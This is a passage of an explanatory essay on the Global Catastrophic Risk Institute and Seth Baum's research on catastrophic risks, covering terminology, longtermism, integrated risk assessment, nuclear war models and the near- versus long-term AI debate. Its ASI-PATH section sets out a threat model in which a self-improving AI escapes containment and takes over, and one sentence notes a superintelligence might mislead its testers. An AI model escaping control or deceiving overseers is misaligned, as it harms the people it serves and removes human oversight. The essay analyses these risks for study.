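# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Seth Baum's work on building a field of catastrophic risk research

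## The founding of GCRI and its place in a young field, 2011 to 2015

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank that studies the major threats to human civilization together: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, artificial intelligence (AI) and others. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. Both came from risk analysis, the established discipline of estimating how likely harms are, how severe they would be and what would reduce them. Specialists had worked on several of these threats for decades, but the field that treats them as one subject was so new that its members had not agreed on a name. *Introduction* (Baum and Tonn, 2015), an editorial for a special issue of the journal *Futures*, lists six names then in use, including "global megacrisis", "ultimate harm" and "survival research".

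### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm human civilization worldwide or destroy it. The main rival term, existential risk, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom's definition, which *Existential Risk* repeats, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. The two terms overlap a good deal. A nuclear war that ended civilization forever falls under both, while one that killed hundreds of millions, but from which humanity recovered within a few centuries, is only a global catastrophe.

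This caused GCRI some trouble with effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and its donors have become a major source of money for work on existential risk. In March 2015 Baum (2015) took questions on the movement's online forum and began by clearing up what he called frequent confusion about GCRI's vocabulary. He explained that the institute concentrated on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what some people mean by existential risk. Some writers, however, use "global catastrophic risk" for anything on the scale of the Second World War, which did enormous damage but may matter little over millions of years of human history. An effective altruist who knew the term in that sense would have thought GCRI was working on a less important problem.

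In later comments on the same forum, Baum said he had a lot of affinity for the idea that the common emphasis on extinction is wrong and that a much wider set of risks merits comparable concern. He felt similarly about the related idea that "existential risk" is either bad terminology or the wrong thing to prioritize. He added that he had not yet developed these ideas properly, largely for lack of funding.

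The strength of the objection depends on which definition it targets. On his website, Baum (2010) takes existential risk to mean that humanity would no longer exist, and notes that Bostrom defines it slightly differently. Baum has a good case against the narrow definition, since it leaves out a collapse that a few million people survive but from which they can never recover. Bostrom's definition already includes that collapse, so the remaining dispute is over whether a catastrophe from which humanity might well recover deserves similar weight. Bostrom's side has difficulties with definition too. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the options, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) still thought it "not completely clear" what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to.

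### Two risk analysts without an office

Baum came to the subject through engineering and climate policy. Baum (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, then a doctorate in geography from Pennsylvania State University in 2012, a year after GCRI began. The dissertation dealt with discounting in climate change assessment. Discounting means counting a future cost or benefit for less than a present one. At 5 percent a year, a million dollars of climate damage a century from now counts as about $7,600 today, so the choice of rate can determine whether cutting emissions looks worthwhile. Anyone who works on discounting has to ask how much people in the distant future matter, and Baum was publishing on it from 2007.

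Baum and Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main professional body. Baum was asked on the forum why they had started a new institute instead of joining an existing one. He answered that they saw none that could work across all the risks with rigorous methods of risk analysis and risk management.

The institute they set up was not part of a university and had no central office. Idealist's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (A Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs Project)*, a nonprofit directory entry, describes people based across the world who coordinate by phone and internet. GCRI is legally a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a fiscal sponsor in Calabasas, California, rather than a separate charity. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that lets smaller projects operate under its legal status. It receives tax-deductible donations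 for a project and typically handles the accounts and paperwork in return for a share of the income. This spares the project the expense of setting up and running its own charity.

GCRI's work cost little. Baum told the forum that it had a small amount of steady funding, which kept it running, but no physical office. In early 2015 he was the only full-time staff member. Some others worked part-time for pay, and people such as university faculty did much of the remaining work as part of their regular jobs.

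### The neighbours, and what Baum told GiveWell

Two university institutes were working on similar topics. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was already established, while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose founders included the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, had barely started. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief survey by a funder with close ties to effective altruism, reported that FHI had the equivalent of 12 full-time employees and about $1.1 million a year. CSER had a board and one employee, whom it shared with FHI. All the organizations working on the general topic together spent a few million dollars a year. Baum's curriculum vitae lists $8,400 and $8,658 as the first two sums for GCRI.

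A university post brought prestige as well as money. Baum observed in 2013 that CSER's founders were using the Cambridge brand to attract important people and attention. But FHI's academic grants often pulled its work toward its funders' interests, so a university post did not provide full independence.

Baum said that GCRI and FHI divided the work informally. FHI would develop fundamental theory and GCRI would make the ideas more applied, though he called this a bit of a simplification. He saw GCRI and CSER as more alike than different. He considered quantitative risk analysis and social science to be GCRI's strengths, and he was proudest of the time he had spent with diplomats and policy people on nuclear weapons, at the United Nations and at think tanks in Washington.

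*A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013) is the fullest record of Baum's early views on the risks themselves. The charity evaluator GiveWell took these notes while looking for causes to recommend to large donors. Baum knew of no credible estimate of the total probability of a global catastrophe over the next decade or two. Rees had given humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving the century, but that figure was sensitive to many details nobody had established. Baum, Barrett and Kelly Hostetler had built a detailed model of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, but its estimates for a single year still ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how likely people are to act on a false alarm. Publishing an estimate may also lead people to take steps that change the probability.

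Baum guessed, with low confidence, that total risk would rise as technology developed. He expected that environmental risk would probably get worse, but thought nuclear risk was falling because the two largest arsenals were shrinking. That judgement about nuclear risk soon looked outdated, and by 2015 he was citing the crisis in Ukraine as a reminder of how much tension remained between nuclear powers.

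Baum named six organizations that worked across multiple catastrophic risks, including GCRI, which he ran. He said there was little research on questions such as which risks deserve the most resources. He said it was not yet clear whether more research would prove worthwhile, but that it was worth trying in order to find out. As GiveWell continued its investigation, it found that most people who compared these risks with one another had some connection to effective altruism.

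Baum had run a blog called Felicifia in the online utilitarian community around 2006 and 2007, before effective altruism had taken shape, and he told the forum he was impressed by how far the community had come. GCRI differed from effective altruism more in its methods and professional setting than in its ethics.

### The far future argument

This ethics is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The standard case for it, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) set it out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, is that technology has raised the risk of existential catastrophe to worrying levels and that society could significantly reduce it. The lives at stake are those of everyone who might ever live, by a typical low-end estimate 10^16 people, nearly all of them more than a century away. With so many people, the argument goes, even a tiny reduction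 in risk has a greater expected benefit than anything one could plausibly do for people in the next hundred years.

Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, uses an older and looser form of the same reasoning. He defines the far future as everything beyond the next several millennia. Some catastrophes would alter civilization's course over that whole span by ending humanity, causing a permanent collapse, or preventing or delaying civilization's greatest achievements. The argument holds that people should confront these threats because they should care how civilization fares over that span. Baum thinks the argument is sound and had used it himself. In this paper, he examines how much of the practical work depends on anyone else accepting it.

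He doubts that many people do. One study he cites found that people discount lives saved 20 years from now at 25 percent a year, and lives saved 100 years from now at 8 percent. At those rates, one life saved today is worth about 87 lives saved in 20 years, or about 2,200 in a century. At 8 percent a year, the longtermists' 10^16 people, if they lived 480 years from now, would count for roughly as much as one person today. In other work, respondents thought humanity should plan mainly for the next 20 years or so, and people gave up more money for friends and family than for distant acquaintances. Elections also reward short-term thinking. None of this tests the far future argument directly, as Baum admits, but all of it supports his doubt. Disbelief in the danger is probably not the main obstacle. In a survey by Randle and Eckersley, which Baum and Tonn describe in their introduction to the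 same issue of *Futures*, 39 percent of respondents in four countries put the chance of humans being wiped out within 100 years at 30 percent or more.

So Baum looks for reasons people already have to prevent catastrophes. The most obvious is that most of the catastrophes could happen soon, so prevention also protects people now alive or their children. The only exceptions he finds across eight categories of risk are a few astronomical events, such as the slow warming of the Sun, and the consequences of sending messages to very distant extraterrestrials.

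Near can still mean several decades or more, however, and many people care little even about that. To reach them, Baum borrows the idea of "co-benefits" from climate policy, meaning gains from an action that are unrelated to its main purpose, and "mainstreaming" from disaster management, which means building protection into something people are already doing. A town that is redrawing its urban plan can also reduce its exposure to storm surge. Insulating a building saves its owner money. Better public health systems help against outbreaks of every size, so nobody has to settle how bad the worst pandemic could be before paying for them, and a space agency that goes to space for science or prestige could add a refuge to the mission. Someone has to find out what the people in charge want before any of this can work, which is why Baum urged forum readers worried about AI to meet AI researchers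 and listen to what they were willing to do. He writes that it "can be disrespectful and counterproductive" to expect people to drop everything because some research concluded that the far future matters more.

Some measures require too much sacrifice to be justified by such reasons, and Baum says they may be justifiable only by their far-future benefits. His examples include a high carbon tax, giving up a risky technology altogether, immediate nuclear disarmament (if it led to more small wars), permanent blockades of island nations to keep out disease, and advanced refuges that can sustain themselves without contact with the Earth's surface. But he concludes that a large portion of the total risk, "probably a large majority", can be reduced without mentioning the far future.

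That estimate is the weakest part of the paper. Baum surveys kinds of risk and kinds of action but leaves weighing them to future research. The weighing matters because the nearer reasons are stronger for some risks than for others. For climate change, he cites a McKinsey study in which many emissions cuts paid for themselves. For AI, he offers general technology regulation and the hope that an AI designed to be friendly to humanity would also help with other problems. If AI makes up much of the total risk, "a large majority" is hard to defend on this evidence. One critic on the forum found most of the paper's examples tenuous. Baum replied that its central ideas had held up quite well, perhaps better than he had expected, and pointed to later work in the same spirit by larger organizations, without claiming to have influenced it.

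Longtermists have a different complaint. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a forum post summarizing a paper by Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that because most existing actors favour the near term, good options for helping the far future, if there are any, should be systematically under-used. If a measure pays for itself, somebody else will probably take it, so a donor's money adds little. Measures that nobody has a nearer reason to take will go undone, and a movement that talks only about co-benefits may never reach them. Baum's own evidence partly answers this, since the McKinsey savings were still available and people leave plenty undone that would benefit them. But he does not dispute the main point, and says that where the costly actions prove necessary, appealing to the far future will be necessary too.

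Nine years later, two longtermist writers took a position close to Baum's and added numbers. Shulman and Thornley (2024), who say that they echo Baum, combine published estimates in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* into a risk of at least 17 percent, over the next century, of a nuclear, biological or AI catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. For an American alive today, this implies about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the next decade, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the present generation, would then justify far more government spending on prevention than now. Shulman and Thornley argue that this spending would cut existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would. Their inputs are speculative, especially the largest, a 10 percent risk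 from AI.

They leave longtermism a small class of goods that do little for people now alive, above all refuges from which civilization could recover. Baum's list included refuges too, but their value was in doubt from the start. In the same 2015 issue of *Futures*, Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation is one of longtermism's founding texts, argued that refuges would not be cost-effective, since some isolated populations already exist and many catastrophes would either spare plenty of people elsewhere or kill the refuge's inhabitants too. If Beckstead is right, longtermists lose the favourite example in their reply, but the reasoning behind it is unaffected. How much the reply matters depends on how much of the total risk only the costly measures can reduce. Nobody had worked that out in 2015, when GCRI was reorganizing itself around an integrated assessment of all the risks and the measures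 against them.

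## One assessment for every catastrophic risk, 2013 to 2024

In February 2015, Baum announced the integrated assessment as GCRI's new flagship project (Baum 2015). Integrated assessments combine research from several disciplines to answer a practical question. Climate economists, for instance, combine models of the atmosphere and the economy to work out how far to cut emissions. GCRI wanted to study all the global catastrophic risks together in this way, so that someone with a limited budget could see which measures would reduce the total risk most.

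Baum and Barrett set out the full plan in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018). They ask what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. In a talk at Cambridge, summarized in CSER's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, Baum also asked which parts of the total risk are most worrying.

### From a list of risks to a budget

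Baum and Barrett compare actions by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They count welfare in the far future as fully as welfare today. If civilization might otherwise last forever, a catastrophe could destroy infinite value. Any action that reduces the risk even slightly then has infinite expected value, so analysts cannot use expected value to rank these actions.

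To get around this, they adapt a formula from Barrett's earlier work:

cost-effectiveness = severity × (probability of catastrophe without the action − probability with it) ÷ cost

They give every catastrophe the same severity, so they can compare actions by how much each reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar. In an invented example, one $10 million programme lowers that probability by 0.4 percentage points, while each of two $5 million programmes lowers it by 0.25 points. Someone with $10 million should fund the two smaller programmes, which together lower it by 0.5 points. Mathematicians call choosing the best combination within a fixed budget a knapsack problem.

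Baum and Barrett acknowledge that the shortcut has a drawback. It treats a catastrophe from which humanity recovers like one that ends in extinction, though they insist on the difference elsewhere in the same paper. They also criticize the philosopher Derek Parfit for ranking extinction as far worse than the death of 99 percent of humanity, because they think this assumes the survivors would quickly rebuild, when they might never do so. And if the severity really is infinite, it may not cancel out, because infinity divided by infinity is not simply one.

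The remaining steps rely less on formulas. Baum and Barrett sort the risks into environmental change, technology disasters, large-scale violence and natural disasters, and look for measures that work across each group. They then want researchers to talk with the officials, business leaders and technologists who would have to act. If an institution cannot take an action, the analysts drop that action from the knapsack problem. If it could act but is reluctant, they add the cost of persuading it. Political facts can therefore change which measures rank best, even when nobody can express those facts as probabilities.

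### How one risk changes another

Some measures help against several catastrophes. Food stockpiles would be useful after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, all of which can block sunlight and ruin harvests. Spare capacity in supply chains helps in even more cases. Other measures reduce one risk but increase another, and nobody can judge those by studying one risk alone.

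The clearest case from GCRI concerns geoengineering. One proposal for limiting climate change is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The particles fall out within a few years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly towards where they would have been without it, which gives society a strong incentive to continue. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) considered a scenario in which a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster causes society to collapse, the spraying stops, and the survivors face rapid warming as a second catastrophe.

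IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, published a summary of the study that includes a decision rule based on this scenario. Under the rule, society should use stratospheric geoengineering if a global catastrophe from climate change alone is more likely than the double catastrophe, assuming that the aim is to minimize global catastrophic risk and that no other form of geoengineering is better. A climate scientist cannot apply the rule without also knowing how likely nuclear wars and pandemics are, which is why Baum argued in *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, published in Scientific American, that the risks have to be studied together.

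Parker (2018) later argued that this kind of sudden warming, known as termination shock, should be much less likely than researchers had assumed, and called for analysis that goes beyond simulations of the worst cases. If termination shock is that unlikely, the double catastrophe is a weaker reason to reject geoengineering. It is still a reason, because a society that could normally restart the spraying might not be able to after a collapse.

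The double catastrophe is an example of a risk-risk tradeoff, in which a measure that lowers one risk raises another. Suppose a hypothetical measure halves risk A, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but raises an equally severe risk B from 2 percent to 2.8 percent. The total rises from 3 percent to 3.3 percent. If B had risen only to 2.4 percent, the total would have fallen to 2.9 percent. If B were half as severe as A, the measure would be worth taking even with B at 2.8 percent, because the 0.8-point increase would count as only 0.4. A fairly small error in estimating B can therefore change whether the measure appears worth taking.

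*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum 2019) examines a real case of this problem. Nuclear explosives could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth. If other methods are available, humanity may need the explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are rare but would be extremely destructive. But a country that keeps nuclear explosives for asteroids could also use them in a war. They might deter a major war or make one far worse. Baum judged that nuclear deflection would tend to increase the total risk, but he had low confidence in this judgement and called the paper a first attempt.

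Asteroid collisions are perhaps the best understood global catastrophic risk. They follow known physics, they have left a historical record, and astronomers can search for the asteroids in advance. This knowledge doesn't settle the tradeoff between asteroid risk and the risk of war, because most of the uncertainty is about war. When Baum (2021) returned to the subject in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, GCRI still saw an acute shortage of research that spans multiple risks.

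### Modelling nuclear war and an AI takeover

GCRI had been working on the probability of nuclear war since its early model of an accidental nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) was much broader, with 14 interrelated scenarios that may include every way a nuclear war could start. It also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, perhaps the largest such dataset then available. Baum and colleagues described the dataset as a first step towards quantifying the probability. Their model can combine estimates of how likely each scenario is into a total, but they did not calculate one.

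The incidents alone are not enough to produce the estimates. Assuming for simplicity that all 60 were equally dangerous, it would be no surprise that none led to nuclear war if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. But even if the chance had been 1 in 30 each time, the world would have had about a 13 percent chance of avoiding war in all 60. It is therefore hard to tell from the record whether the incidents carried little risk or the world was lucky.

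A companion paper, *A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War* (Baum and Barrett 2018), covers what happens after the weapons explode and traces the connections from nuclear war to other major risks, including global warming and pandemics. The model has five main branches, for heat, blast, ionizing radiation, electromagnetic pulse and human perceptions. GCRI drew particular attention to the secondary effects on infrastructure, the world economy and people's psychology. The model helps analysts avoid leaving out an important kind of harm, but they cannot use it to determine whether civilization would recover. In their paper on integrated assessment, Baum and Barrett call the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the whole subject.

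Their model of AI catastrophe, ASI-PATH (2017), deals with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI with much greater than human intelligence. It is a fault tree, a tool from safety engineering that starts with a failure and works backwards to everything that would have to go wrong first. For a superintelligence to take over and cause a catastrophe, all of the following must be true:

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
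2. Someone creates a "seed AI" that begins to improve itself.
3. Containment fails, so the AI becomes superintelligent and gains the capacity to take over.
4. Humans fail to give it goals that would avoid a catastrophe.
5. It does not adopt harmless goals on its own.
6. Nothing deters it, whether people, another AI or something else.

An analyst calculates the probability of the whole chain by multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. In an invented example, if each probability is 50 percent, the total is 1.6 percent, and if each is 90 percent, the total is 53 percent. Two experts who differed this way, by 40 percentage points on every condition, would reach totals that differ by a factor of more than 30.

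The model is more useful for showing where people could intervene, since making any one of the conditions false blocks this route to disaster. Baum and Barrett say much of its value comes from laying out the assumptions, and that its estimates will often be uncertain. It covers only an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, so even perfect inputs would not give the total risk from AI.

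*What are the odds?* (2025), a commentary on a similar model in which several layers of protection must all fail, raises two further difficulties. First, the layers are related, which makes disaster more likely than someone with no evidence either way might first suppose. In ASI-PATH, for example, a careless developer might fail at both containment and goal design, so an analyst who treats those failures as independent will underestimate the risk. Second, the range of possibilities is itself uncertain, and no calculation can correct for a route to catastrophe that the modeller never thought of.

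### The argument over methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about existential hazards and found many of them poor. In one case, two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza experiments would cause a pandemic, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Every source they reviewed on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

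The review rates ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. These are six of them:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical or statistical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
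| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

Beard and colleagues placed fault trees, GCRI's usual tool, in the middle of the methods they reviewed. Bayesian networks extend fault trees by representing how one part of a system depends on another. Beard and colleagues praised Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear war as an example of good practice, but left the model with 14 scenarios out of their review because it gives no overall probability.

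Baum responded the same year in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He called the review excellent and concluded from it that methods that are easier to use tend to produce worse results. The table largely supports this. That is a problem for an institute as small as GCRI, because the method with the best ratings is also the least accessible, and Beard and colleagues advise that only better-resourced groups attempt it.

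Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepting that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but they thought researchers could easily improve on both. For example, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and explaining the reasoning behind a number takes an author almost no effort. Few of the researchers they reviewed had done either.

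Beard and colleagues are right about these easy improvements, but the improvements have limits. Training works because people make predictions and find out whether they were right, and nobody can do that for the end of civilization. They note that even the best forecasters became much less accurate when predicting more than a year ahead. A researcher who follows their advice will be more honest about an estimate, but the estimate won't necessarily be closer to the truth. Baum's tradeoff still applies to anyone who wants a more accurate one.

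Baum also argued that people only sometimes need a probability to make a decision. Food stockpiles, for example, are useful whether a nuclear war or an asteroid is the likelier threat. Tradeoffs depend much more on probabilities. Baum had already written in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (2018) that numbers should arguably be central to decisions about disarmament and about keeping missiles ready to launch, because these decisions set one risk against another. Beard and colleagues agree that tradeoffs require quantification. But the numbers are also least dependable for tradeoffs, because a small error can reverse the answer.

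### The global catastrophe threshold

Baum's reply also separates the chance that an event happens from the chance that it is bad enough to bring down civilization, two probabilities that people often confuse. If a nuclear war had a 10 percent chance of happening (again an invented figure), and 1 in 20 such wars would end civilization, the risk of losing civilization this way would be 0.5 percent. The second probability depends on the global catastrophe threshold, which is the minimum severity that counts as a global catastrophe. Some researchers set it at the death of 10 percent of humanity, some at 25 percent, and others define it by damage to the systems on which civilization depends.

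Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, uses the threshold to argue that climate change should be classed as a global catastrophic risk. Baum argues that uncertainty generally strengthens this case, because the less anyone knows about how bad an event could be, the harder it is to rule out the worst outcomes.

Suppose the best guess for an event's severity is 5 on an invented scale, the threshold is 25, and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, is 5, the event has about a 0.003 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If the standard deviation is 10, the chance is 2.3 percent, around 700 times higher, even though the best guess has not changed. Baum notes that more uncertainty does not always raise the chance of crossing the threshold, since the extra uncertainty could be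 entirely about milder outcomes.

He therefore objects to definitions that exclude a risk because its outcome is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and doubts that heat stress would cause one even at 20°C of warming, since people could survive on some coasts and at high altitudes. Baum replies that they might not, especially if those places proved bad for farming. He reads Ord's definition as excluding any event that leaves even a tiny chance of humanity achieving its potential. That reading is rather strict, since one can call something destroyed while admitting a remote chance of repair, but Baum's argument that people might not survive the heat does not depend on it.

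In 2021, Beard and another group of co-authors had found that nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, had a clear and credible mechanism for global catastrophe, but climate change did not. Baum thinks the two are much more alike. Extreme warming could exceed what the human body can tolerate, while extreme cooling could make normal farming impossible, and people might survive either with enough preparation. Milder versions of either would probably cause a global catastrophe only through a longer chain of events, such as famine leading to war or disease.

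This is a good argument for taking climate change seriously, but it does not help much with setting priorities. By the same reasoning, almost any poorly understood threat belongs on the list until someone shows that it cannot cross the threshold. Baum guards against this by excluding risks with a trivially small chance of crossing the threshold, but he does not say what counts as trivially small. He also leaves others to determine the size of the climate risk, which is needed to solve the knapsack problem.

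GCRI never finished the integrated assessment as planned. GCRI's *Publications*, a list that runs to 2024, includes papers on nuclear war, AI, asteroids, pandemics, climate change and food supplies, and one on the risk of a takeover by large language models, but no completed assessment of all the risks together. Baum and Barrett described their paper as a concept and "some initial work", and it remains the fullest statement of the project. GCRI identified the main risks, modelled several in detail and studied a few of the tradeoffs, but it did not publish an estimate of the total risk or work out which set of measures would reduce it most for a given budget.

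## Reconciling the near-term and long-term AI camps, 2016 to 2026

Without a finished assessment, GCRI could not say how much of a limited budget to spend on AI. People who worked on AI were arguing over a narrower version of the same question, which was whether to worry about existing AI or about future machines that might be far more intelligent than people. In an October 2016 column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) argued that they did not have to choose, because some measures would help with both.

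The dispute had sharpened since 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how superintelligent machines might escape human control, and celebrities including Elon Musk took up the warning. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times that this was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One of those problems was racially biased software that led to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

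Baum's clearest example of common ground was the technical problem of avoiding negative side effects, in which a machine built for one purpose also does some other harm. An army may want a drone that attacks terrorists without killing civilians, and in the distant future people may want a superintelligence that trades shares without physically attacking anyone. Research on this problem could serve both camps. The parallel is limited because a superintelligence, unlike a drone, might try to mislead the people testing it.

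### Redrawing the factions

Baum expanded the column into an academic paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018), which appeared online in 2017 and in print the next year. He calls the two camps presentists, who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and futurists, who want it on long-term AI that could radically transform the world. He admits that this is a generalization and that some experts want attention on both.

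He then looks for the reasons behind each position. Some futurists are scientists who want to build a machine with general intelligence, even if their work has little practical use for now. Others start from ethics. They think future lives count as much as present ones, as in the far future argument, and came to AI because they believe it could change the course of civilization. When deciding what deserves attention, they compare advanced AI with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly consider biased software.

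Presentists mostly want to work on systems they can build and test. Early predictions of human-level AI had failed, and many researchers feared that more talk of it would damage their reputations. Some presentists study the harm AI does to society, while others think that is someone else's job.

Baum notes that people who oppose racial bias and people who put the far future first can both appeal to the principle that everyone counts equally. He finds it ironic that the second group applies this principle to so many future people that racial bias today can look minor.

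Each camp includes both societalists, who want AI developed for its impacts on society, and intellectualists, who want it developed for its own sake. Baum proposes dividing the field between these two groups rather than by near-term and long-term focus. Societalists can still do intellectually ambitious research, and they will go on disagreeing about which harms matter most, as people do in ordinary politics.

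Baum argues only briefly for societalism, saying that AI researchers are not above the law or morality and that everyone has a responsibility to help society. He acknowledges that some people reject this and says that a fuller defence is beyond the scope of the paper.

A bigger problem is that almost anyone can claim to be a societalist. An AI company can say it is acting for the good of society, and so can the campaigners who want to stop it from building AI. The two categories also leave out people who build AI for profit or military advantage. Baum later gave commercial motives more attention. His website describes a 2021 paper on how people inside and outside AI companies can push them towards the public interest even when it conflicts with profit (Baum, 2026).

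### What both camps could do

In the 2018 paper, Baum recommends three kinds of work. The first is changing social norms so that AI researchers see benefiting society as a normal part of their job. He would start with issues such as discrimination, military robots and the safety of self-driving cars, because researchers can see that these matter without believing any forecast about superintelligence.

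Baum gives two reasons why this should also help with long-term AI. First, researchers who start thinking about ethics may come to care about future generations, as many futurists did. Second, norms last, so researchers who are used to asking about harm would still ask about it if today's long-term AI became near-term AI. He supports the second point by analogy with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which have endured. But those norms took generations to spread, so the analogy is most reassuring if advanced AI is a long way off.

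The second kind of work is technical research. Baum's example is a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues. They described the problems in terms of near-term systems, but Amodei said in an interview that the same problems would matter for long-term AI and that people from both camps had praised the paper.

The third is policy. In his column Baum had complained that computer scientists have less of a tradition of working with government than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers, and that high private salaries keep AI experts out of public service. He suggests fellowships and permanent government posts for them. Legal scholars who learn the technical details to answer today's policy questions will also be better prepared for more advanced systems. Legislators could keep laws from going out of date by phrasing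 them in general terms, for instance by telling developers to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society, but courts would struggle to enforce a law that vague.

Baum advises people in both camps that emphasizing near-term AI will often be worthwhile, because researchers and officials are more interested in it. This is the strategy of his 2015 paper on the far future, and it suits American public opinion. According to *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 forum post, Americans are very sceptical of AI, largely because of concerns such as power use and job losses rather than extinction. Yet many voters in both parties seem to want dangerous AI development to slow down.

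### Other ways to divide the subject

Baum also looked for common ground in the period between the near term and the long term. *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society* (Baum 2020) proposes the medium-term AI hypothesis, that the medium term is important from the perspectives of both camps. For example, a regulator founded in that period could deal with the harms of the day and still be in charge when more advanced AI arrived. Baum examined governance institutions, collective action, companies and the military, and found some support for the hypothesis, though some cases were unclear.

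Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that each camp has reasons to take the other's work seriously. Futurists should care about today's policies, collaborations and research directions because these could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Presentists could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans. Their argument goes a little further than Baum's search for shared projects, because it gives each side a reason to value work it would not do itself.

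Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone doubted that "near-term" and "long-term" were good labels in the first place. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate four questions that the labels run together:

- Capabilities: does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
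- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher give priority to effects on a very large scale?

Each question has a range of answers, and a researcher can be at the near-term end on capabilities and the long-term end on impacts. Today's algorithms might, for example, entrench inequality for generations or permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers who think in terms of two camps will neglect these long-term effects of near-term AI.

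They also think the labels lead people to misread each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. The real disagreement was over whether work on the danger today was important and likely to achieve anything. Baum's paper is less helpful with a dispute like this, because he wants the two sides to stop arguing about priorities and work on projects they share.

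Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the gap* that the near-term and long-term camps could cooperate on selected AI policies. They borrow the legal idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

Opposition to new data centres is a possible example. One person may oppose them because of the electricity they use, and another because they speed up the development of dangerous AI. In July 2026, Baum wrote that he was pleased that public opposition was shifting policy and hurting AI companies' business models. But in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Holly Buck argues that a moratorium on data centres would not halt AI, only change its geopolitics, the companies' strategies and who can use the technology. Aaron Regunberg replies that a moratorium is leverage for winning democratic control of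 AI. An alliance built on this policy could easily break up once the companies make concessions, because people who wanted leverage would then lift the moratorium, while people who want to slow AI down would want to keep it.

### The objection from AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people, argues that the two camps cannot be reconciled while one of them reasons as longtermists do. In the group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could in theory be complementary, but they object to how longtermists compare those harms.

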